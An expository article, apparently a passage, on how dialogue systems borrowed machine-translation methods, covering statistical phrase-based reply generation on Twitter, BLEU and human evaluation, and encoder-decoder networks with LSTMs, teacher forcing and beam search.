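# Conversation as Translation: Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention in Dialogue Systems

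## Translation, conversation and how systems are scored

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or by voice. In 2011 researchers began to build them using methods from machine translation, treating the user's latest message as the sentence to translate and the program's reply as its translation. This became the standard way to generate conversation around 2015, because translation researchers had just invented the sequence-to-sequence model with attention, a neural network that could learn from almost any kind of paired sequences. It remained the standard until language models trained on whole transcripts replaced it.

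Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, a tutorial, illustrates the two tasks with one English sentence that serves as the output of the first and the input of the second:

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Translation from Japanese | kare wa ringo wo tabeta | he ate an apple |
| Conversation | he ate an apple | good, he needs to slim down |

The Japanese sentence and the English one mean the same thing. The remark about slimming passes judgement on the person who ate the apple rather than reporting that he ate it, and it makes sense only if both speakers know him. To a program, however, both rows have the same form, with one sequence of words as input and another, usually of a different length, as output. Software that can estimate from examples which outputs belong with which inputs can therefore run on either row. The translation framing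 takes advantage of this by treating the utterance the system receives, the message, as the source sentence and the utterance it produces, the reply, as a translation into the same language.

Replies can depend only loosely on the messages they answer, as comments on social media show. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation* (Ji, Lu and Li, 2014) reproduces a post from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. The post's writer is watching the sunset on a first day in Hawaii with a large glass of wine. Seven people commented. One wanted photographs, one asked to come along next time, and one told the writer to stop showing off because the rest of them were still in the lab writing code. Another asked when the writer's talk would be, which makes sense only if one knows that the trip was for a conference. All seven are good replies but no two mean the same, whereas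 seven translations of the post would differ in wording but share one meaning.

### Rules, retrieval and pipelines

The oldest dialogue systems ran on hand-written rules. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that scanned the user's sentence for keywords, each of which had templates for taking the sentence apart and building a reply from the pieces. One template looks for "you" followed later by "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program keeps the word in between and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the same with any other verb. Weizenbaum cast the program as a psychotherapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The original code turned up in an archive in 2021, after at least fifty years in which nobody had seen it, and Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, report that they had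 it conversing again in December 2024. Such rules need no data, but a person has to write them, and the program has little to offer on any subject that person did not foresee.

A retrieval system, by contrast, compares the incoming message with a store of messages and replies that people have exchanged, and returns one of those replies instead of composing a new one. Ji and colleagues built a store of 618,104 comments on 38,016 Weibo posts. Their program selected promising candidates and scored each on several measures, including the words that the new message shared with the old one, the words that it shared with the candidate reply, and a learned measure that could connect "Italy" with "Sicily". It then added up the scores, using weights fitted to examples that people had labelled as suitable or unsuitable. The top candidate was suitable 64% of the time. The output is normally fluent because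 a person wrote every stored reply, but a reply may refer to a detail of the message it originally answered that is missing from the new one.

Dialogue systems built for a task, such as booking a flight, were usually pipelines. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Shalyminov, 2020) describes four stages between the user's text and the system's reply. Language understanding extracts the useful details from the user's sentence. A state tracker enters them in a form, with slots for the place of departure, the destination and the time. The policy then chooses an action, such as asking for a missing time or querying a database, and language generation puts the action into words, in older systems by filling in a template. The form makes the design reliable but also limits it, since a form for flight bookings has no slot for unrelated remarks. These systems also took a lot of work to build.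 The grammar of Phoenix, a language-understanding system from Carnegie Mellon University, had about 13,000 rules, and later systems that learned from examples often depended on experts to annotate those examples.

### What a translation system learns

Statistical machine translation, the standard before neural networks, starts from a parallel corpus, a large collection of sentences in one language, each matched with its translation in another. Institutions that publish everything in several languages are a convenient source, and Philipp Koehn's *European Parliament Proceedings Parallel Corpus 1996-2011* covers 21 European languages. The system uses these pairs to estimate the conditional probability P(E | F) of a target sentence E given a source sentence F. It then translates F by searching for the E that maximizes this probability.

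The difficulty is that most sentences are new. No table of whole sentences, however large, will contain the one that the user has just typed. Brown et al. (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, broke the problem into two easier estimates and a search. The step rests on Bayes' rule:

P(E | F) = P(E) × P(F | E) / P(F)

The source sentence stays fixed during the search, so P(F) is the same for every candidate and can be ignored, leaving the product P(F | E)P(E). The translation model, P(F | E), is high when E accounts for the content of F. The language model, P(E), is high when E looks like a normal sentence of the target language, regardless of the source. For the Japanese sentence above, "apple an ate he" has the right words but a very low P(E), while "he ate a pear" is good English but has a low P(F | E). The best candidate must score reasonably well on both. Separating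 the two models also allows the language model to be trained on any text in the target language, translated or not.

A language model in this older and narrower sense assigns a probability to a sentence word by word. The probability of "she went home" is the probability that a sentence begins with "she", times the probability of "went" after "she", times that of "home" after "she went", times the probability that the sentence then ends. The simplest models get these probabilities by counting. Neubig uses a corpus of three sentences: "i am from pittsburgh", "i study at a university" and "my mother is from utah". "i" occurs twice, once before "am", so the probability of "am" after "i" is 1/2.

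The sentence "i am from utah" is not in the corpus, so a model that counts whole sentence openings gives it a probability of zero. A model that uses only the previous word can assemble it from word pairs that are in the corpus. Two of the three sentences begin with "i", "i" is followed by "am" half the time, "am" is always followed by "from", and "from" is followed by "utah" half the time. The probability is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/6. Practical models used the previous few words instead of one, and they reserved a little probability for combinations that never occur in the data.

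When conversation is treated as translation, F is the message and E is the reply. The language model still keeps the output fluent. Because a message and its reply don't mean the same thing, the other factor no longer measures agreement in meaning, but whether people tend to answer messages like F with words like those in E. Neural models from 2014 onward dropped the two-part product and estimated P(E | F) directly, one output word at a time, but they also learned it from pairs.

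### Conversation as a parallel corpus

Treating conversation as translation was attractive largely because large collections of posts matched with replies had become available. Ji and colleagues name the lack of large volumes of real conversation as one of the main reasons for slow progress in the field. Some earlier systems drew on collections of questions and answers, which held only a few thousand pairs even after researchers enlarged them automatically. Then people began to hold informal conversations on public websites that recorded which post each reply answered. In *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011) were the first to generate replies with a phrase-based translation system. They collected about 1.3 million conversations from Twitter. Twitter linked each reply to the post before it, so they did not have to match the pairs themselves.

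In a pipeline, an expert labels what the user wants. Treating conversation as translation requires no such labels, because the reply a person wrote is itself the training example. Ritter and colleagues used no rules, templates or representation of the user's intent, hoping to build a system that could respond on any subject. Two decades of work on translation had already produced programs for learning from paired sentences. The data still needed some cleaning. Ji and colleagues, who gathered their Weibo pairs for retrieval, discarded very short comments such as "Wow", removed likely advertisements, and kept only the first 100 comments on each post, because later ones often addressed other commenters instead of the post.

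There was also a linguistic argument for treating conversation as translation. Ritter and colleagues give the example of a user making soup who writes that "it smells gorgeous" and gets the reply "I'll bet it looks delicious too!" The "it" in the reply refers to the soup, "looks" corresponds to "smells", and "delicious" to "gorgeous". Messages and replies often have such links, which resemble those between a sentence and its translation. But Ritter and colleagues warned from the start that a message and its reply do not mean the same thing, so far more outputs are acceptable than in translation, and that large parts of either may have no counterpart in the other. To test whether these partial links are enough to learn from, researchers needed a way to score replies.

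### Perplexity, BLEU and human preference

Conversation researchers adopted translation's evaluation methods along with its models. The easiest to compute is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text. It is *e* raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the words of the text. If a model gives every word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, and it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words at each step. A model that gives half the words a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/32 also has a perplexity of 8, because the average logarithm is the same. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

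For a dialogue system, the test text consists of replies that people gave, and perplexity measures how well the model predicts each reply from the message it answers. The model doesn't have to write replies of its own, so perplexity is quick to compute, but it doesn't show whether the system's own replies would be good. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if both models are tested on the same text, divided into words in the same way.

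BLEU, by contrast, scores the text a system writes. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced it in *BLEU* (2002) for translation, where human evaluation could take weeks or months and developers wanted to know the effect of each day's changes. They assumed that the closer a machine translation is to a professional human one, the better it is. The program therefore counts how many words of the output also occur in a reference translation, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If the reference is "he ate an apple" and the output is "he ate the apple", three of the four words match. Only one of the three two-word sequences, "he ate", matches, and none of the longer ones do.

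Two corrections keep systems from exploiting the count. An output that consists of "the" seven times would score 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat", so a word earns credit only as often as it appears in the reference, which brings the score down to 2/7. Very short outputs would also do too well, and for these there is a brevity penalty. If *c* is the total length of the output and *r* that of the reference, the penalty BP is 1 when *c* is greater than *r*, and otherwise *e* to the power 1 − *r*/*c*. An output half as long as it should be thus loses about 63% of its score. With p₁ to p₄ for the shares of matching sequences of one to four words, the whole formula is:

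BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

If any of the four shares is zero, the product is zero, as it would be for the apple sentence on its own. Researchers therefore compute BLEU over a whole test set rather than sentence by sentence.

BLEU scores lie between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply them by 100, and even human translators score far below the maximum. On 500 sentences translated from Chinese, with two references for each, three commercial systems scored between 0.05 and 0.09. A human translator who was a native speaker of neither language scored 0.19, and a native English speaker scored 0.26. Human judges ranked the five in the same order, which was the main evidence that the measure worked. With four references instead of two, the native English speaker's score rose to 0.35, so scores are comparable only when the references are the same. BLEU relies on good outputs having similar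 wording, and it proved a poor guide to the quality of conversation. If someone had answered the news about the apple with "was he hungry?", the reply would have shared only one word with "good, he needs to slim down".

The more direct method is to ask people. In a pairwise preference test, judges see a message with two replies from different sources and choose the better one. Ritter and colleagues used a typical procedure. They drew 200 Twitter posts at random from a later period than the training data, generated a reply to each with both systems, and showed the two replies in random order to three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers were told that a reply should stay on the topic of the post and make sense as a response. The majority decided each case, and each judgement cost one cent.

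If the two systems were equally good, each should win about 100 of the 200 comparisons. Chance alone would rarely produce a lead as large as 115 to 85, so a larger lead is reasonable evidence of a real difference. Judges often disagree about which reply is better. In most of the comparisons by Ritter and colleagues, the agreement coefficient was between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, so two judges picked the same reply roughly 60 to 70% of the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable because both replies may be good, or both bad.

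A preference percentage also means little unless readers know what the system was compared with, because a system with poor replies can win nearly every comparison against a weak opponent. Ritter and colleagues used both a very weak opponent and a very strong one. The weak one picked replies at random from those that occurred at least twice in the training data. The strong one was the set of replies that Twitter users had actually written, excluding those that completely ignored the post.

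## Replies made by statistical translation, 2003 to 2015

Before anyone used a translation system to write replies, researchers had applied translation models within a single language to tasks such as question answering, where a program searches a large collection of documents for the answer to a factual question. Looking for sentences that share words with the question often fails. For example, "Who is the leader of France?" closely matches the text "Hadjenberg, who is the leader of France's Jewish Community", which doesn't answer it. Echihabi and Marcu (2003), in *A Noisy-Channel Approach to Question Answering*, treated the question as a garbled version of the sentence that answers it, just as the translation model P(F | E) treats the source sentence as a garbled version of the target. Their program took the sentences that a search engine had found, tried each word in turn as the answer,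 and chose the sentence and answer that made the question most probable.

In a summary with the same title, Koksal, Ozgur and Percin (2013) report the results as a mean reciprocal rank, which awards 1 for a correct answer in first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and averages over all the questions. The noisy-channel program scored between 0.325 and 0.354. A competitor that had finished between second and seventh in recent years of TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems, scored 0.291. In *Automatic Question Answering*, Soricut and Brill extended the approach to questions whose answers need more than one fact, and trained their models on a million question-answer pairs from the web.

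In *Monolingual Machine Translation for Paraphrase Generation*, Quirk, Brockett and Dolan (2004) trained a translation system to reword English sentences in English, using pairs of English sentences from news reports about the same events. Unlike a reply, a paraphrase keeps the meaning of its source. Dolan later worked on the Twitter system with Ritter and Cherry.

*Practical Language Processing for Virtual Humans* (Leuski and Traum, 2010) applied the comparison with translation to dialogue. Leuski and Traum's software, NPCEditor, let people build animated characters that answer spoken questions. One character, a life-size soldier on a screen named Sergeant Blackwell, talked with more than 100,000 museum visitors. Scriptwriters wrote a character's answers in advance and linked sample questions to each. Leuski and Traum treated questions and answers as samples of two different languages, because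 words such as "who" and "what" are much more common in questions, and used the linked pairs as a parallel corpus.

When a visitor asks a new question, the program weights each sample question by how well its words match the new one. It then uses these weights to average the word frequencies of the linked answers. The average shows which words a suitable answer is likely to contain, and Leuski and Traum interpret it as a translation of the question into the language of answers. The program returns the stored answer whose word frequencies are closest to this average.

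On Blackwell's 1,261 sample questions and 60 groups of answers, the program's first choice was right 62.0% of the time. A version that only compared questions with other questions was right 57.8% of the time, so the translation step added about four percentage points. A standard classifier, which also ignored the wording of the answers, reached 53.1%. But the characters could only give prewritten answers.

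### A phrase-based system for Twitter

Ritter and colleagues removed that restriction by having the translation system compose the reply. They used Moses, an open-source toolkit for phrase-based translation. Moses uses a phrase table, which lists short word sequences in the source language with their possible counterparts in the target language and the probabilities of those counterparts. To translate a sentence, Moses divides it into phrases from the table and assembles an output from their counterparts. There are too many combinations to try them all, so it extends the output one phrase at a time and keeps only the most promising partial versions at each step, a method called beam search.

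If *s* is the message and *r* a possible reply, the system looked for the *r* with the highest score:

score(r) = 0.5 log P(r) + 0.2 log P(s | r) + 0.2 log P(r | s) − 0.2 J

P(r) comes from the language model and is high for well-formed replies. The next two terms come from the phrase table and measure how well the phrases of the message and the reply go together, in each direction. J penalizes repeating the message. Under Bayes' rule, P(r) and P(s | r) would be enough, with equal weights. A log-linear model like this one can include any number of other measures, each with its own weight. Translation researchers usually choose the weights that give the highest BLEU score on a sample of text. Ritter and colleagues kept Moses's default weights for the language model and the phrase table because they had no automatic measure of reply quality to maximize.

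They estimated the phrase table from the 1.3 million Twitter conversations and added about a million more replies to the language model's training data. They kept only the opening post and the first reply from each conversation, so the system had no context to work with and specialized in answering posts that start a conversation.

### Parroting

With Moses's standard settings, the system mostly repeated the message. When a user wrote that their soup smelled gorgeous, it replied "i'm slowly making this soup ...... and you smell gorgeous!" People answer a post about soup in so many ways that hardly any word except "soup" turns up regularly in the replies. Pairs of identical words therefore had the strongest associations in the data and dominated the phrase table. This rarely happens in translation between languages because they share few words. Copying the input at least preserves the meaning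 in a paraphrase, but it is useless as a reply.

Ritter and colleagues first deleted every phrase pair in which one phrase contained the other, such as "soup" and "this soup". This left similar pairs such as "it smells gorgeous" and "you smell gorgeous". To discourage these, they added the Jaccard similarity, J, which is the number of distinct words the two phrases share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The "gorgeous" pair shares one word out of five, so J is 0.2. "i love you" and "love you too" share two out of four, so J is 0.5.

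Penalizing repeated words makes more sense than banning them, since people do repeat some of each other's words. For example, "love you too" is a good answer to "i love you", and "happy birthday" is a good answer to a message that mentions "my birthday". Ritter and colleagues used both repairs in all their translation systems, so their experiments do not show how much either contributed. Other researchers later tried translation software without such repairs on Weibo, where it also did badly.

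### Finding phrase pairs without word alignment

The usual way to build a phrase table starts with word alignment. Software examines the whole parallel corpus to match the words in each source sentence with words in the target, and then collects groups of neighbouring words that correspond to each other. Some exchanges on Twitter suit this method. In "what time u get out?" and "i get off at 5", "u" corresponds to "i", "get" to "get", "out" to "off" and "what time" to "at 5". But in another exchange, a user challenged anyone still awake to name three Kevin Costner movies "that dont suck". The reply, "easier question please", answers the challenge as a whole, and no single word in it corresponds to "Kevin" or "movies".

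The alignment software couldn't distinguish the two kinds of exchange, and its standard procedure produced many false links. To get more reliable links, Ritter and colleagues ran it from message to reply and from reply to message, and kept only the links it found both times. This left an average of 1.7 links per exchange, which is very little to build a phrase table from. Pairs of French and English sentences from news commentary averaged 14, though some of the difference is probably because news sentences tend to be longer than tweets.

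So they skipped word alignment. They considered every pairing of a phrase of up to four words in a message with a phrase of up to four words in its reply, and applied Fisher's exact test across the whole corpus to decide which pairings to keep. Johnson, Martin and colleagues (2007) had used this test for ordinary translation in *Improving Translation Quality by Discarding Most of the Phrasetable*. It gives the probability that two phrases would occur together at least as often as they do if there were no connection between them.

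Suppose that a corpus has only 20 exchanges. Four of the messages contain "wish me luck", five of the replies contain "good luck", and three exchanges have both:

| | Reply has "good luck" | Reply lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message has "wish me luck" | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Message lacks it | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

If the phrases were unrelated, the five replies with "good luck" could be any five of the 20, which can be chosen in 15,504 ways. In 480 of these, the five include exactly three of the replies to the four "wish me luck" messages (4 ways to choose the three, times 120 ways to choose the other two). In another 16, they include all four. The probability of three or more is (480 + 16)/15,504, or about 3%, which suggests that the phrases are connected.

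Now suppose that three of the same four messages got a reply with "lol", but that 15 of the 20 replies in the corpus contain "lol". The two phrases again occur together three times, but the probability of three or more co-occurrences by chance is now about 75%, because "lol" is common throughout the corpus. The test thus favours replies that go with a particular message over those that go with any message.

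The test can make a pair of rare phrases look significant even if the pair has occurred only once. If two phrases each occur once in the corpus, and in the same exchange, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/N, where N is the number of exchanges. With 1.3 million exchanges, that is less than one in a million. The table was too large for the computer's memory with all of these one-off pairs, and would have shrunk to 201,000 entries without them. Ritter and colleagues settled on 5 million entries, including an arbitrary selection of the one-off pairs, so about 96% of the table came from phrases that had each appeared only once.

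Translation depended much less on phrase pairs that occurred only once. When Johnson and colleagues removed all such pairs from a French-English table, 1.4 million remained, seven times as many as would have remained in the Twitter table. Their corpus, with 688,000 sentence pairs, was only about half the size of the Twitter corpus, although they allowed phrases of up to eight words. In most of their tests on European languages, they could discard roughly 90% of the table without lowering the BLEU score.

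The strongest pairs in the Twitter table include several typical exchanges, such as "how are you" with "i'm good" and "wish me luck" with "good luck". Others only share a topic, such as "potter" with "harry", "ice" with "cream" and "michael" with "mj". People who answer a post about Michael Jackson often write "mj", but it isn't a reply to "michael". The test can detect that two phrases tend to occur in the same exchange, but it doesn't distinguish a reply from a paraphrase or a related word.

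Ritter and colleagues also left out the reordering model, which in translation estimates how far a phrase should move from its position in the source sentence. This helps in translation because word order usually differs between two languages in regular ways. In the Twitter data, a phrase's position in the reply had little to do with the position of the corresponding phrase in the message. For example, "what time" comes at the start of a question, but the corresponding "at 5" comes at the end of the answer. The system relied on the language model for word order.

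### What the judges preferred

Ritter and colleagues tested the finished system against five alternatives, each on a new sample of 200 posts. Two were retrieval systems. One found the stored post most similar to the new one and returned the reply to it, and the other returned the stored reply most similar to the new post. A third alternative was the same translation system with a phrase table from the standard alignment software. The BLEU scores in the table are on a scale of 0 to 100, and the only reference is the reply a person gave.

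| Opponent | Judges preferred the translation system | BLEU, translation system | BLEU, opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random common replies | 88.0% | 1.17 | 0.10 |
| Reply to the most similar post | 64.5% | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| Most similar reply | 59.3% | 0.84 | 1.53 |
| Translation with standard alignment | 57.7% | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| Replies by people | 14.5% | not reported | not reported |

The wins over retrieval surprised Ritter and colleagues, who had expected judges to mark the translation system down for bad English. For example, it told someone who hated watching movies in the living room, "me too , what movies are you doing in room ?" They concluded that judges cared more about whether a reply fit the details of the message than about its grammar. When a user who was cycling to a place called "the arc" hoped not to melt into the pavement, the translation system replied, "good luck on your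 bike ride arc". The second retrieval system returned a reply asking whether a cup would melt.

However, both retrieval systems were basic. They used the default similarity measure of Lucene, a search library, without the learned weights that Ji and colleagues later used on Weibo. The results therefore show that translation could beat simple retrieval, but not how it would have done against a better retrieval system. The gain from replacing standard alignment was also fairly small. The 57.7% result is just high enough to be unlikely by chance, and the judges agreed with each other less in this comparison than in any other.

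Judges preferred the human replies by a wide margin, though the translation system would probably have won more often if Ritter and colleagues had kept the human replies that ignored the post, such as "How have you been? I haven't talked to you in a while." Some of the system's wins were deserved. When a user wrote "I'm the invisible man", it replied "man , you could never be invisible", which judges preferred to a human reply about still being able to see the user's face "surrounded in blue".

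BLEU ranked the systems in the same order as the judges in four of the five comparisons for which Ritter and colleagues reported it, including one between the two retrieval systems. In the fifth, the second retrieval system scored almost twice as high as the translation system, which the judges preferred. The scores were also very low, whereas the human translators in the original BLEU experiments scored 19 or more on the same scale. At this level, the choice of test posts matters a great deal. The same translation system scored from 0.84 to 1.23 depending on the sample, a much larger difference than the 0.09 between the two ways of building the phrase table. Ritter and colleagues thought the agreement was enough to encourage work on a similar measure for dialogue, but not enough to make BLEU immediately useful.

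### Adding words from earlier turns

A system that sees only the latest message has little information to work with when that message is short. In *Context-Dependent Automatic Response Generation Using Statistical Machine Translation Techniques*, Shin, Sasano and colleagues (2015) address this problem within the translation framing, which they call the "monolingual dialogue setting". In their example, one person asks whether something is going on today, the other answers that it's their dad's birthday, and the first says "What?!" A natural reply is "Oh, you didn't know?", but the translation system, given only "What?", replied "that".

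The example also shows a problem with length. Alignment software relies on long sentences usually having long translations, but in conversation a one-word message can get a long reply, or the reverse. Shin and colleagues tried to solve both problems by copying important words from earlier turns into short messages, so that "What?!" became "(today birthday) What?!" This makes the message ungrammatical, but the language model learns only from replies, which the method leaves unchanged, so it can still keep the output reasonably fluent.

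They compared two ways of choosing the words. The pair-based method applies Fisher's exact test to pairs of words in neighbouring turns and keeps the words from pairs with a p-value below 0.0001. It starts with the latest message and the turn before it, and moves further back if it needs more words. This favours subjects that people keep returning to, but it can miss a word that nobody repeats. In another example, two people mention the NBA, the American basketball league, then exchange "I'm not" and "How come?" before one of them mentions LeBron, a player. The token-based method can recover "NBA" because it searches the whole conversation for words with a high tf-idf score, which are frequent there but rare in other conversations.

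During training, both methods added words to each message until it was as long as its reply, if they could find enough. When a system is in use, the reply's length isn't known in advance, so in the tests the methods added words only to messages shorter than the training average of ten words. The training data consisted of 425,547 Twitter conversations with about 1.4 million message-reply pairs. In each conversation, two people alternated for three to eight turns.

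For each of 400 conversations, ten workers on Mechanical Turk saw part of the conversation and ranked four possible replies by how relevant they were to its topic. One was the real reply, one came from a system built to the design of Ritter and colleagues, and two came from the new methods. The pair-based method did better than the older design in 287 conversations, worse in 81 and equally well in 32. The token-based method did better than the older design in 280 and worse in 85, and neither new method was clearly better than the other. The pair-based method beat the real reply in only 58 conversations and lost to it in 314. BLEU was 0.82 for the older design and 0.89 for the pair-based method, but Shin and colleagues did not consider this good evidence of better replies.

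The new methods often beat the older design, but not by much. Their average rank was 2.67 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), compared with 2.99 for the older design and 1.66 for the real replies. It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing what people had said earlier. In roughly half of the 400 conversations, the latest message was long enough that the system added nothing to it. Even if the pair-based method had won all the other conversations, at least 80 of its 287 wins must have come from cases where both systems received the same message. The advantage in those cases must have come from training, perhaps because the additional words had made short messages easier to match with their replies.

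Copied words also carry no information about who said them. In one test conversation, the first speaker wishes the second a happy birthday and jokes that "you gotta die", and the second answers "What? Lol". For the first speaker's next turn, the pair-based method produced "thank you man you know me", which workers ranked well above the older system's "lol yea". The reply fits the birthday topic, but the wrong person is giving thanks. Shin and colleagues suggest that a later system could weight words differently depending on which speaker used them.

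## The encoder-decoder and attention, 2014 to 2015

A phrase table stores every phrase as a separate entry. If the training data show that "good luck" often answers "wish me luck", the system can't use that to answer "wish me well". Neural networks avoid this problem by representing each word as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that the network adjusts during training. Words that people use in similar ways tend to get similar vectors, so what the network learns about one word also applies to others like it. In Neubig's example, a model that counts word sequences needs separate counts for every pairing of "cow", "horse" and "goat" with "consume", "chew" and "ingest", whereas a neural network can learn from some of the pairings and generalize to the rest.

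In 2014, researchers at the University of Montreal and at Google used such vectors to build the encoder-decoder model, which translates a sentence without a phrase table, word alignment or a separate language model. Later that year the Montreal group added attention.

### Recurrent networks and gates

An ordinary neural network takes an input of fixed size, but sentences vary in length. A recurrent network gets around this by taking in one word at a time and keeping a running summary in a vector called the hidden state. If x_t is the vector of the word at position t, and h_{t−1} is the hidden state after the previous word, the new hidden state is:

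h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

W, U and b contain the weights the network learns, and the function tanh squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. The weights are the same at every position. For the message "i miss you", the network computes h₁ from "i", h₂ from h₁ and "miss", and h₃ from h₂ and "you". The last state therefore depends on all three words and their order.

To predict the next word, the network uses the hidden state to score every word in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing the results by their total. The network can in principle use words from much earlier in the sentence, unlike a model that counts short word sequences. In Neubig's example, "He doesn't have very much confidence in himself", the choice between "himself" and "herself" depends on "He", seven words earlier.

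In practice, plain recurrent networks rarely learn such distant connections. Training relies on the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the error in a prediction. To connect "himself" with "he", the gradient has to pass back through every step in between, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.5, only about a thousandth of the gradient remains after ten steps, too little to have much effect on the weights. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. If the factor is well above 1, the gradient becomes too large for stable training.

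The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997, reduces the problem with a second vector, the memory cell c. The version in common use updates the cell and the hidden state like this, with ⊙ for multiplying two vectors element by element:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ u_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here u_t is new information, which the network computes from the current word and the previous hidden state. The vectors f_t, i_t and o_t are gates, with elements between 0 and 1. The forget gate f_t controls how much of the old cell remains, the input gate i_t controls how much new information enters, and the output gate o_t controls how much of the cell reaches the hidden state. Where the forget gate is close to 1, the old value carries over almost unchanged and the gradient passes back almost undiminished. The network can store the fact that the subject is "he" until it has produced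 "himself", and then clear it.

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced a simpler alternative, now known as the gated recurrent unit (GRU). It has no separate cell. An update gate z_t mixes the old hidden state with a candidate for the new one, h̃_t:

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

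A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. If the update gate stays at 0.01 for an element of the hidden state, about 82% of that element's original value remains after 20 words. If the gate stays at 0.5, only about a millionth remains. Cho and colleagues called the gates crucial because they could not get meaningful results with plain tanh units.

### From one sequence to another

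An encoder-decoder model consists of two recurrent networks. The encoder reads the source sentence, and its last hidden state summarizes the sentence. The decoder is a language model that starts from this summary and writes the output one word at a time. Cho and colleagues trained the model on pairs of English and French phrases and added its scores to the phrase table of a Moses system, which raised BLEU from 33.30 to 33.87. They did not yet use the model to translate whole sentences.

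Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, had the network produce the entire translation. Each training sentence ends with a special end-of-sequence token. When the encoder reaches this token in the source, its final state becomes the vector v, and the decoder starts to write. The decoder stops once it produces an end-of-sequence token of its own, so the output can have any length. If x is the source and y₁ to y_m are the output tokens, including the last one, the probability of the output is:

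p(y | x) = p(y₁ | v) × p(y₂ | v, y₁) × … × p(y_m | v, y₁, …, y_{m−1})

This is the word-by-word product of an ordinary language model, except that every factor also depends on the source. Suppose the message is "i miss you" and the reply is "me too". If the model gives "me" a probability of 0.4, "too" 0.9 after "me", and the end token 0.8 after "me too", the reply has probability 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288.

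The networks were large for their time. The encoder and decoder were both four-layer LSTMs, with each layer taking the hidden states of the one below as its input. The vector v consisted of 8,000 numbers. Training on 12 million sentence pairs took about ten days on eight graphics processors (GPUs).

When Sutskever and colleagues fed in the source sentence backwards, the BLEU score rose from 25.9 to 30.6. They suggested, without claiming a complete explanation, that reversal puts the first words of the source next to the first words of the translation, so the model can quickly learn some connections and build on them. This depends on the two languages having similar word order, as English and French do, whereas in dialogue a reply need not begin by answering the start of the message.

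Sutskever and colleagues also pointed out that a translation is close to a paraphrase of its source. To predict translations well, the encoder therefore has to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. When the model is trained on replies instead, the formula stays the same, but the encoder only has to preserve whatever helps predict how people answer.

### Training, and what changes in use

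Training adjusts the weights to make the correct outputs more probable. The loss for each correct token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the sum of these is the cross-entropy loss. For "me too" and the end token, the three losses are about 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The average is about 0.4 per token, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity, about 1.5. Reducing the loss therefore also reduces the model's perplexity on the training data.

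During training, the model predicts each word of a reply from the correct previous words, which is called teacher forcing. If the correct reply is "me too", the model receives "me" when it has to predict "too", even if it would have started the reply with "i". In use, there is no correct reply, so the model continues from its own words. If one of them is a mistake, the decoder may end up in a state that never occurred in training, where it is likely to make further mistakes.

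Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed a remedy. At each word, their program chose at random whether to give the model the correct previous word or one the model had predicted. It used mostly correct words at first and more of the model's own as training went on. In an image-captioning test, this raised the BLEU score from 28.8 to 30.6. Using only the model's own words from the beginning lowered the score to 11.2, probably because an untrained model's words are nearly random.

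Scheduled sampling has a weakness, however. If the model predicts "i" at the start of "me too", the correct second word is still "too", so the model learns to write "i too". *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) similarly objects that a sequence mixing correct and predicted words can differ in meaning from the correct one. Researchers also disagree about how much harm teacher forcing does. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) notes that earlier remedies improved results, but that there was no evidence they did so by fixing the mismatch between training and generation. Its own measurements do show that errors accumulate.

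### Choosing the output

A trained model assigns a probability to every possible output, but there are far too many outputs to compare. The simplest method, greedy search, takes the most probable word at each step, which can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose the model from the earlier example gives "i" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "me" 0.4. Greedy search then chooses "i". If the best continuation is "know", with a probability of 0.4, followed by the end token with 0.8, the reply "i know" has a probability of 0.16, below the 0.288 for "me too".

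Beam search, which Moses applies to phrases, keeps several partial outputs instead of one. With a beam of two, it keeps both "i" and "me", extends each with every word in the vocabulary, and again keeps the best two. Now "me too" is ahead of "i know" by 0.36 to 0.20. In Sutskever and colleagues' experiments, a combination of five networks scored 33.00 BLEU with greedy search, 34.50 with a beam of two and 34.81 with a beam of twelve, so a narrow beam gave most of the benefit.

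Beam search favours short outputs because each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, and a wider beam is better at finding these short outputs. Researchers often compensate by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of words. But *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) found that widening the beam improved translation quality only up to a point, then made it worse. An alternative to beam search is to draw each word at random according to its probability. Neubig suggests this for dialogue systems, so that the same message doesn't always get the same reply.

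### The fixed-vector bottleneck

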